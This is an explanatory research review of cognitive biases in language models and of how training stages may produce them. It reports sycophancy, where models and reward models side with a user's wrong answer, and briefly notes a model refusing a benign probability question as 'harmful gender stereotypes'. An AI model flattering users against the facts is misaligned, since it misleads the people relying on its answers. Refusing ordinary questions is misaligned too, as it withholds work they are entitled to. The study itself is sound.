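# Cognitive biases in language models and how preference training affects them

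## Cold biases, motivated errors and the stages of model training

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one fragment at a time. They make systematic errors of judgment. Some resemble errors that psychologists first found in people, and others look more like flattery. A model can make both kinds of error on the same factual question.

Gandhi was 78 when he died. Suppose that a model answers 78 when a user asks for his age at death, but answers 84 when the user puts an irrelevant sentence before the question, "The slot machine stopped on 114". In a new conversation, the user asks without the slot machine sentence and adds, "I think the answer is 84. What do you think the answer is?" The model again answers 84, but only this time is it siding with a belief about Gandhi's age that the user stated.

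The Gandhi answers are invented, but both prompts follow real experiments. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put slot-machine lines and similar irrelevant numbers before 40 questions, such as the weight of a pelican. They asked each question 100 times with the number and 100 times without, and counted it as affected when the answers differed reliably and by more than 20% on average. The share of affected questions was 5% for the reasoning model Qwen3-235B, about 13% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for the very small Llama-3.2-1B. (The measure picks up any shift, including one away from the irrelevant number, so some of this may not be anchoring in the strict sense.)

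The "I think the answer is" wording comes from *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), which tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. Every model became less accurate when the user's opinion was wrong. Of the 21 wordings tested, "We think the answer is X", which presents the opinion as shared, lowered accuracy the most. When X was wrong, average accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points lower than when the user gave no opinion.

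### Bias as departure from a norm

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm in judgments or choices. Random slips don't count. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a survey by Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), uses a similar definition. The norm, which people can dispute, may be a fact, a rule of logic or probability, or a requirement of consistency.

The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) offered models a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. They treat the gamble as the rational choice because its expected value is higher, at $3,200. That standard is too strict, because a cautious person may value the first $3,000 far more than the next $1,000, and few economists would call that person irrational for taking the sure money.

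The objection doesn't rule out a weaker norm, which requires only that a person's choices be consistent with each other. The experiment also has a control version, which offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, a quarter of the original chances. If u(x) is how much someone values a sum x, with u(0) = 0, the $4,000 gamble is better in the control version when 0.20 × u(4000) > 0.25 × u(3000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 × u(4000) > u(3000), which is the condition for preferring the gamble in the other version. So anyone who chooses the $4,000 gamble in the control version but the sure $3,000 in the other violates expected utility theory, whatever their taste for risk.

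Two norms for probability judgments need names because researchers often run them together:

- Coherence is agreement of a set of probability judgments with the rules of probability. "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, and people who judge otherwise, as many do in the well-known Linda problem, commit the conjunction fallacy.
- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is calibrated, then about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

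If a model gives heads 99% and tails 1% on every toss of a fair coin, its judgments are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%, but badly calibrated because heads comes up only about half the time. Calibration can also depend on things that have no bearing on the facts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, improved it by up to 26% by presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it and then asking the model how confident it was in that answer.

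The norm is harder to state for sycophancy, because a user's opinion is some evidence. In tests by Seo and colleagues, correct opinions raised every model's accuracy. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Agreeing with a user who is right, or who has given a good argument, does not count.

### Cold and motivated error in people

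A cold bias comes from how someone processes information, or from how a question presents it, and does not depend on what anyone wants to be true. The classic source is *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). In one experiment it describes, subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some subjects were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high for the group with more engineers, but the two sets of subjects gave nearly the same probabilities. When a sketch contained no useful information, they answered 50% regardless of the mix.

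No answer in that task was more pleasant than another. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance to a stereotype, a shortcut that usually works but sometimes leads to large errors. Anchoring, in which people's estimates are drawn toward a number they have already seen, is the same kind of bias.

Motivated errors favour the conclusion the reasoner wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and argued that such wishes work through ordinary cognitive processes. Someone who wants to believe they are academically successful recalls past successes more readily than failures, and then draws a conclusion that feels objective. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a neutral observer.

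Psychologists argued for years about whether motivated errors exist. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach self-serving conclusions because their prior beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they want them to be true. The same difficulty arises with language models.

Kunda also counted the wish to be accurate as a motive. In the studies she reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments, or who knew that a mistake would matter, showed less anchoring and relied less on first impressions. The same incentives did little to reduce hindsight bias or some failures to account for sample size. She argued that wanting to be right helps only if a person has a better method and recognises it as better. An incentive for accuracy may therefore reduce some cold errors but not others.

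### What "motivated" means in a model

Calling a language model's error "motivated" is an analogy. Here it means that the error follows what the user wants or what training rewarded, not that the model wants anything.

Human-style motives do not seem to transfer well to language models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on ten models, including the cues that had pushed human subjects towards their party's position. No model's responses correlated strongly with the human pattern. The evidence is patchy, because several models declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from some or all of the comparisons. It also does not bear on sycophancy, which favours the conclusion the user wants and requires no motive in the model.

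Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They found that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic adopt false claims from experts and reference works even more often than false claims from the user. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference. On this account, sycophancy is mostly a failure to weigh evidence properly, which would make it much closer to a cold error.

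That objection seems right against the idea that the model is performing for an audience, but it is weaker against the idea that training has a role. If training rewarded agreement often enough, the resulting habit could persist whether or not a prompt mentions who is watching. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, between default credulity and agreement that a model learned because it was rewarded. Either could produce the second "84" in the Gandhi example, and a single answer cannot show which one did.

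### The stages of training

Developers train a chat model in stages. Each stage has a signal that measures how good an output is, and training adjusts the model to improve that measure. An error can influence training only if it changes the signal, so for each stage we can ask which errors would change it.

The first stage of training, text prediction, produces a base model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually follows. This penalty measures only how poorly the model predicts human writing, so if a writer made an anchored estimate, predicting that estimate lowers the penalty. Sumita and colleagues suggest that models can inherit biases from human text in this way.

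Instruction tuning usually applies the same penalty to a much smaller collection of instructions with good answers. The model is now penalised for departing from the demonstrated answer. This would discourage anchoring if the collection included questions containing irrelevant numbers, paired with sound answers. If the demonstrated answers are biased, training encourages the bias.

Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better, instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores gives the predicted probability that a rater will prefer one to the other. The chat model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward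 model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference.

Whether a rater can notice a bias matters a great deal in preference training. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt. Anchoring shows up when answers to a prompt with the anchor are compared with answers to one without it, and the rater never sees that comparison. A rater who is shown 84 and 86 as Gandhi's age at death, and does not know the right answer, cannot tell that both are too high. Agreement with the user, by contrast, is visible within a single prompt, and a rater can reward it without meaning to reward an error.

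Some evidence suggests that raters' tastes get into the training signal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced models' overconfident wording to human annotators' bias against expressions of uncertainty. Reward models can also favour a user's mistaken answer. In tests from *One Bias After Another* (2026), five reward models switched from the right answer to the user's wrong suggestion in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the reward model and question set.

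Training on checkable rewards replaces the rater's preference with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. An answer of 84 for Gandhi's age would get no reward, whether the slot machine or the user had prompted it. But this method covers only questions with a checkable answer, and the choice between a gamble and a sure $3,000 has none. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence unless developers score that too, and bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still gets rewarded. Rewarding accuracy can strengthen a sound method only if the model already uses that method some of the time, which loosely parallels Kunda's point about incentives.

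In practice, developers repeat and mix these stages, and the literature uses loose labels for them. Many papers write "RLHF" or "alignment" for everything that happens after text prediction. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), for instance, takes the weakening of some intuitive errors between earlier GPT models and ChatGPT as a sign of what "alignment training" does, although those models differed in more than one stage. Pate and colleagues call models without an assigned personality "base LLMs", although all the models they tested had gone through chat training. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses "motivated reasoning" more broadly than this report does, to include shifts towards an answer that a hint in the prompt suggests.

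### The bias score and its floor

Researchers usually measure a bias with two sets of prompts that differ only in the element that should cause it, which is present in the treatment prompts and absent from the control prompts. Itzhak and colleagues define the bias score as the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks the biased option minus the share of control prompts on which it does. If those shares are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

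A model that answers at random also scores zero, because with two options it picks the biased one half the time in both conditions (0.50 − 0.50 = 0). A model that cannot follow the question therefore looks as unbiased as one that reasons perfectly. This floor problem is most serious for base models, which often handle direct questions badly.

Even the score that indicates no bias depends on the test's design. In tests of the decoy effect, the treatment prompt adds a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two, and people tend to move towards the option that looks better by comparison. If the researchers rotate the order of the options, a model that always picks the last one will choose the option the decoy favours in half of the control prompts and a third of the treatment prompts. Its score is 0.33 − 0.50, or −0.17, the same as for random guessing. Itzhak and colleagues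 report scores of −0.15 and −0.17 for DaVinci, the base version of GPT-3, and note that it chose the last option almost every time. The increase from two options to three is enough to explain these scores, although they look like a bias opposite to the human one.

There is also a ceiling. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, chose the more expensive target in nearly 100% of control prompts, so a decoy could not have made the target more popular, and its score was −0.18. Some other measures avoid the floor by requiring consistency. One test that Sumita and colleagues used shows a model the same two answers in both orders and counts how often it prefers whichever comes first. Guessing scores 0.25 on this test, and a model gets zero only if it picks the same answer in both orders or always picks whichever comes second.

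In a comparison between a base model and its chat version, accuracy on control prompts matters as much as the score. A rise in the score from zero to 0.20 could mean that chat training introduced a bias, or that the chat model had started to process the options, including the element that misleads people.

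## Which biases appear when finished models take psychology tests

Most evidence of cognitive bias in language models comes from finished models, meaning those released after every stage of training. Researchers rewrite a classic psychology experiment as paired control and treatment prompts and compare the answers. The method is cheap and works on commercial models whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote 30,000 such pairs covering 30 biases and ran them on 20 models for less than $800.

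### One anchoring pair, from prompt to score

One of their pairs casts the model as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. The control prompt lists eleven allocation levels, from 0% to 100%, for the manager to choose from. The treatment prompt adds only a question just before this choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The 87 is arbitrary. The model answers the two prompts in separate conversations. It can reason freely before choosing, and a follow-up prompt then extracts its choice.

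Suppose a model answers 30% without the anchor and 50% with it (invented numbers). Most of Malberg and colleagues' tests divide the shift by the larger of the two answers, which gives 20/50, or 0.40. The score is positive when the shift is in the human direction. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, which reused 30 of these pairs in October 2026, divides by the full width of the scale, which gives 20/100, or 0.20. Scores from the two papers therefore aren't comparable, even on identical items. Dividing by the larger answer also gives a lot of weight to small shifts near the bottom of the scale. A move from 0% to 10% gets the maximum score of 1, while a move from 80% to 90% gets 0.11.

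Another weakness is that the treatment prompt adds a whole question as well as a number, and the question might change the answer whatever number it contained. Some later experiments compare a high anchor with a low one, so that both prompts include the extra question.

### Early tests, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 a series of tasks from cognitive psychology. According to *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024), GPT-3 did as well as human subjects or better, but small changes in wording could make its performance collapse, probably because the original tasks were in its training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Suri and colleagues (2024) found anchoring, framing effects and conjunction errors in the next generation, GPT-3.5.

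Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested language models on reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, it is tempting to say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. The smaller OpenAI models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. Larger ones gave the tempting answer, and GPT-4 was nearly always right. The floor problem applies here too, since the weakest models made few human-like errors, just as the strongest did.

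Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi separated those two cases by sorting wrong answers into those that matched the usual human error and those that did not. They gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each. GPT-3.5 made the human error in 22% of its responses and some other error in 44%. The figures were 4% and 15% for GPT-4, and 17% and 61% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Many of these errors were bad arithmetic or faulty logic. The models also often gave different answers to the same prompt. Three of the tasks had rewritten versions that people find easier, but these helped the models on only one of the three. The largest Llama 2 model gave no answer 42% of the time, and in one case its response was that a question about a bank clerk contained "harmful gender stereotypes".

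Yang Chen and colleagues put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through 18 tests drawn from research on business decisions. The publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), reports human-like biases in nearly half of the tests, but not base-rate neglect or the sunk-cost fallacy. GPT-4 calculated more accurately than GPT-3.5 but sometimes showed stronger biases on judgment calls. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much stronger these biases were.

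Still, the split between calculation and judgment calls helps organise later work. Some test questions have an answer that anyone can check by logic, arithmetic or looking it up. Others, like the marketing budget question, have no right answer, and the only norm is that irrelevant changes to the question should not affect the answer.

### Questions with a checkable answer

Recent models make few of the classic errors on probability problems that state the numbers plainly. For example, if a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, the probability of having the condition after a positive result is 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8%. Someone who neglects the base rate will give an answer closer to 90%. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave 40 new problems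 of this type to models that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so well in the preliminary round that Jhang dropped base-rate neglect from the formal hypothesis tests.

Presentation still matters, at least for weaker models. When Jhang put the numbers in short prose stories in a follow-up pilot, Qwen3-8B was off by an average of 30 percentage points and GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, by 11. The pilot used only four stories, so these estimates are rough.

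Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text, so that other software can act on the result directly. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 41,500 responses from it in the autumn of 2026. It chose the right answer to nine reflection problems, three of them reworded, in all 500 attempts at each. It also always answered a famous conjunction problem correctly, but it always got an altered version wrong.

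Anchoring is on both sides of the division, because a number can pull a factual estimate as well as a free choice. Jhang tested factual questions with anchors of 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and told the model that an unrelated random-number generator had produced them. The anchoring index is

[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

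The index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For a true value of 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, so estimates of 110 and 100 would give an index of about 0.12. Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, which is close to copying the random number. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also showed small effects.

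An anchor may have little effect on a factual question when the model already knows the answer and doesn't have to estimate it. In Jhang's preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers that he cut back their formal anchoring tests. The low anchoring scores are reassuring for people who ask these models for facts, but they are weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it has to guess.

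Jhang also tried to reduce anchoring by asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. This cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

The order of search results can sway a model that must look for its own evidence, even when the question has a definite answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds with questions such as who directed an invented symposium in 2003. The first page of search results always contained one document that supported the right name and one that supported a wrong name, and only their order varied. Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. When the prompt supplied all the evidence at once, order had no detectable effect in nine of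 the ten models.

Xiao and Yu call this anchoring, though no number is involved. It may be less irrational than it looks. The agents had three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, so they could easily end up with one document on each side, although the full set favoured the right name by three to two. To give a name, an agent would then have to break the tie somehow, and order is one way. Some of the models declined to choose in most runs, which is arguably the better response. But ties don't explain the whole effect. In the 200 runs that listed the wrong name first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document with the right name only 58 times. It gave the wrong name in none of those 58 runs and in 43% of the other 142.

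### Questions where only consistency counts

Most items in the large test batteries have no right answer. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found that the average score was in the human direction for the vast majority of the biases. The highest average was 0.54, for information bias, a preference for gathering more information even when it cannot affect the decision. Framing averaged 0.41, anchoring 0.39, and loss aversion and hindsight bias 0.33 each.

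The models strongly reversed two biases, status quo bias (the preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (investors' habit of selling winners and holding on to losers). In both cases, the models favoured change.

Models varied widely around these averages. Anchoring ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku, and loss aversion from zero to 0.73. Neither size nor general capability predicted how biased a model was. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found a similarly wide range, with answers that fitted the human bias in 18% to 57% of instances. These are percentages of answers, whereas Malberg and colleagues' scores measure a shift between paired prompts, so the two cannot be compared.

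Malberg and colleagues' average of bias scores without their signs needs careful reading because it counts noise as bias. That average is 0.36 for the models and 0.54 for a program that picks options at random, since random answers differ a lot between the two prompts. The random program's signed average is close to zero, as it should be.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of bias. Its judgment items come from Malberg and colleagues' collection, so the two sets of tests are not independent evidence. The average shift on those items was small, between 2.7 and 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. But the average combines items on anchoring, base rates, sunk costs and status quo bias, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

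*CogBias* found much larger order effects. When the models compared two texts, changing their order changed the choice in 30% to 66% of cases. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Telling them to ignore order greatly reduced the bias on opinion questions, but a similar warning made the judgment biases slightly worse.

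### A framing effect that changed sign

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* is harder to reconcile with the earlier batteries. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on six biases with five items each. Every model showed anchoring in the same direction as people, and the average was 0.16. Framing averaged −0.34, reliably opposite to the human direction, although Malberg and colleagues had found +0.41 on the collection the items came from. Loss aversion was lower still, at −0.59, but results varied so much between items that this could be chance.

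The paper suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed newer models past neutral. That is possible, and random noise is a less likely explanation because all seven models leaned the same way. But a difference in how the two papers scored the items would also shift every model in the same direction, and the paper cannot rule that out. It isn't safe to conclude that framing effects in language models have reversed until someone tests the old and new models with the same scoring procedure.

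The loss-aversion scores give some indication of a model's appetite for risk but little evidence of error. In Malberg and colleagues' test, the model chooses between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with equal chances of winning λ*a* and losing *a*, where λ is greater than 2. They describe the gamble as the better option on average, but its expected value, (λ − 1)*a*/2, exceeds *a* only if λ is greater than 3. For any λ between 2 and 3, a model that maximised expected value would take the sure gain and count as loss averse. Even when λ is above 3, preferring the sure gain may be ordinary caution, as in the certainty-effect test.

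Extra reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's susceptibility to any of the six biases. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the same model can answer with reasoning switched on or off. But Claude's reasoning never averaged much above 800 tokens (fragments of text), and GPT-5.1's was far shorter, so the test is weak evidence about long deliberation. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five items that tested it, but only by about a tenth.

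Jhang's tests of newer models found less bias. In his status quo items, the prompt stated that chance had decided which option was the current one, and switching cost nothing. None of the models he formally tested showed a confirmed preference either way, although advice from an informed adviser changed their answers a lot. This suggests that some earlier results, in either direction, came from prompts that implied a reason to keep or change the existing arrangement, though it doesn't prove that the bias is absent.

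Four of the model configurations overcorrected for hindsight bias. Jhang told them how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set that aside and judge how likely the outcome had seemed beforehand. They gave slightly lower probabilities than when they had not been told the outcome, whereas people usually give higher ones.

### Sunk costs

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with a project because of what it has already cost, when only future costs and benefits should count. Finished models mostly avoid it in ordinary questions about investment. The 18-test study found no sign of it in ChatGPT. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested a related bias, escalation of commitment, and found an average of −0.07, slightly opposite to the human tendency.

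Xiao and Yu looked for something similar in search agents. They gave each agent a record of ten earlier searches that led nowhere, and measured how often it then switched to a more productive line of inquiry. Compared with an equally long record of neutral searches, the dead-end record lowered the switching rate by 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Qwen3-Next, an older open model, the rate fell from 87% to 23.5%.

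However, this probably differs from the human fallacy, which comes partly from feeling responsible for a losing course of action. To test whether responsibility matters for models, Xiao and Yu described the same dead-end work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and found no detectable difference for any model. A simpler explanation is that models tend to continue whatever pattern is already in their context. Either way, an agent with a long unproductive history is more likely to continue with a failing approach.

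### When the choice stays put and the probability moves

Most of these experiments record only the option the model picks. Jev also reports the probability it assigns to each option, which reveals shifts in probability that don't change its choice.

The clearest case is framing. In the best-known test, people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. In the gain version, one saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the same outcomes as deaths. The share of people who choose the certain option falls from 72% in the gain version to 22% in the loss version. Jev's share fell from 100% to 97%, which on its own would suggest that framing has almost no effect on Jev.

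The probabilities changed far more than the answers did. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the average probability of the risky option by about 34 percentage points. With two options, Jev's reported confidence equals twice the probability of the preferred option minus 1, so we can calculate the probabilities from it. When the outcomes were described as gains, confidence was about 90%, which means the risky option had a probability of about 5%. When they were described as losses, confidence was 16% to 25%, which puts that probability at around 40%. Since Jev returns whichever option is more probable, a move from 5% to 40% almost never changes its answer. A chatbot that drew its answers at random from the same probabilities would have switched about a third of the time.

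In an edited framing task, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses. The loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points. Wording had opposite effects in the two tasks, and two scenarios are too few to say which effect is typical.

The sunk-cost test gave a similar but milder result. Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses, but mentioning money already spent raised the probability of investing by 5 to 6 points in the original scenario and about 9 in the edited one.

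A modest change in probability can also produce a large change in choices. Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one risk completely when another option would prevent more harm overall. In an edited task with two equally expensive programmes, Jev picked the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it was listed second, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first. The average probability behind those choices fell by only 14 points, from 67% to 53%, but this had a large effect because 53% is so close to the point where the choice flips. How much a bias shows up in choices therefore depends on how close the decision was to begin with, and a test that uses only lopsided decisions will miss much of the bias.

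To test anchoring, Imperatrice and colleagues adapted a German experiment in which legal professionals rolled dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. The professionals' average sentence was 5.28 months after a roll of 3 and 7.81 months after a roll of 9, a difference of 2.53 months. Jev's prompt stated that two dice had been tossed and gave their total. Its average sentence rose from 6.25 months to 6.55, a difference of 0.30 months.

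Those two differences aren't directly comparable. Jev had to spread its probability over a fixed scale from 3 to 9 months, and the researchers computed the sentence as a weighted average. Its confidence was very low, and a completely undecided model would average 6 months whatever the dice showed, so the scale may have shrunk the effect. The average sentence also fell between rolls of 2 and 4 before it started to rise, so a higher roll didn't always lead to a longer sentence. We can say that an irrelevant number affected Jev's output, but not that Jev is eight times less prone to anchoring than a judge.

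Other models also show shifts in probability that may not change their choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages, such as one about a foul smell, before moral dilemmas. In ambiguous dilemmas, the probabilities that GPT-4.1 and three small open models gave to each action moved by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the moral action by up to 30 points compared with no passage, but by no more than 9 compared with a neutral passage. Much of the larger drop therefore seems to come from adding any text at all, the same weakness noted above in the anchoring pair.

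The table lists the main results. A positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans, and the scales differ between papers.

| Bias | Models and date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and others, November 2026 | Close to the right answers | Jhang |
| Anchoring, factual questions | Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, November 2026 | Index 0.95 and 0.04 | Jhang |
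| Anchoring, management choices | 20 models, October 2024 | Average 0.39, range −0.05 to 0.67 | Malberg and colleagues |
| Anchoring, management choices | 7 models, October 2026 | Average 0.16, positive in all | *The Long Road to the Same Answer* |
| Anchoring, sentencing | Jev, October 2026 | 0.30 months (2.53 in people) | Imperatrice and colleagues |
| Framing | 20 models, October 2024 | Average 0.41 | Malberg and colleagues |
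| Framing | 7 models, October 2026 | Average −0.34, reversed | *The Long Road to the Same Answer* |
| Framing | Jev, October 2026 | Choices moved 3 points, probabilities 34; in an edited task, 0 and 11 the other way | Imperatrice and colleagues |
| Sunk cost, investment | Jev, October 2026 | No choices changed; probabilities rose 5 to 9 points | Imperatrice and colleagues |
| Sunk cost, search | 9 models, November 2026 | Switching fell by 0 to 63.5 points | Xiao and Yu |
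| Zero risk, edited task | Jev, October 2026 | Biased choice in 0.4% or 34.4% of responses, depending on option order | Imperatrice and colleagues |
| Status quo | 20 models, October 2024 | Strongly reversed | Malberg and colleagues |
| Status quo | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and others, November 2026 | No confirmed effect | Jhang |
| First-option preference | 3 models, April 2026 | 77% to 79% (37% by chance) | *CogBias* |

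### Where a bias came from

A paired-prompt test can show that an element of the prompt changes a finished model's answers, but not which stage of training is responsible. For example, GPT-4o's anchoring score of 0.60 in Malberg and colleagues' battery would be the same whichever stage had produced the bias.

Comparing different models doesn't show whether preference training causes a bias, because the models differ in too many ways at once. Malberg and colleagues found that some models from the same family had similar bias profiles, but such models may share training text as well as fine-tuning methods. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tentatively attributes its reversals to preference training, but it tested none of its models before that training. *CogBias* goes further and classifies the preference for first-listed options as a bias that arises from "LLM training dynamics such as RLHF",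 although all three of its models were chat models. That classification is a hypothesis about cause, and testing it requires comparing the same model before and after a stage of training, or copies of one model that differ only in their fine-tuning.

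## The conjunction fallacy in familiar and altered problems

The best-known test of probability judgment is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judge whether it is more probable that Linda is (a) a bank teller or (b) a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose (b).

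That answer breaks the conjunction rule, which states that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. The rule holds because A can happen in only two ways, with B or without it:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The last term can't be negative, so P(A) is at least as large as P(A and B). Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description. Of these, 900 are active feminists and 50 are bank tellers, and 40 of the bank tellers are active feminists. The probability of (a) is 5% and that of (b) is 4%. Linda's description makes her very likely to be a feminist, but the 40 feminist bank tellers are still among the 50 bank tellers.

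People who choose (b) usually also think that Linda is more likely to be a feminist than a feminist bank teller. They judge the conjunction more likely than one of its parts but not the other, which psychologists call a single conjunction fallacy. In a double conjunction fallacy, people judge it more likely than both parts.

The conjunction rule is a requirement of coherence, so researchers can easily test for violations without knowing Linda's actual job. But the Linda problem is famous, and language models have been trained on a lot of text about it.

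### Famous wording and fresh wording

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, it identified the Linda problem in roughly its original wording and avoided the conjunction fallacy. After slight changes to the story, it chose the conjunction. It also made the error when the story contained no relevant evidence. These were informal trials with a handful of prompts, so they don't measure how often GPT-4 made the error.

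Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, did the experiment systematically on nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They generated hundreds of new conjunction problems, changed one detail at a time, and counted how many of a model's answers flipped between right and wrong. If the detail doesn't matter, flips in each direction should be about equally common. If, hypothetically, 60 answers flipped one way and 20 the other, the test statistic would be (60 − 20)/√(60 + 20), or about 4.5, which is far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

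In one test, the prompt began with a worked example, the Linda problem with its correct answer, and then posed a new conjunction problem. Across 500 problems, every model did worse when the person in the worked example was called Bob instead of Linda, even though the example's logic and the new problem stayed the same. The most likely explanation is that the name "Linda" triggers what the models learned from text about the famous problem, which helps them with other problems of the same type.

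Two other changes were to the problem itself. One problem describes Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who is passionate about his cultural heritage. The models chose "law enforcement worker and participates in cultural preservation organizations" over "law enforcement worker" more often than they did when the added activity was learning the ukulele. The ukulele may not be an irrelevant hobby for a Pacific Islander, but the pattern held over 400 problems. Models also did worse on problems about celebrities such as Taylor Swift than on the same problems with an ordinary name.

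Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models mostly exploit surface patterns and are not yet "genuine reasoners". The Bob result is good evidence that familiarity helps. The Kai result is different because Tversky and Kahneman's account predicts the same effect in people, who are tempted by an added detail when it fits the stereotype. If any effect of wording were enough to show that something is not a genuine reasoner, most humans would not be genuine reasoners either.

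Remembering a familiar problem can also hurt a model's performance. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 famous puzzles as lightly as possible to make the answers obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

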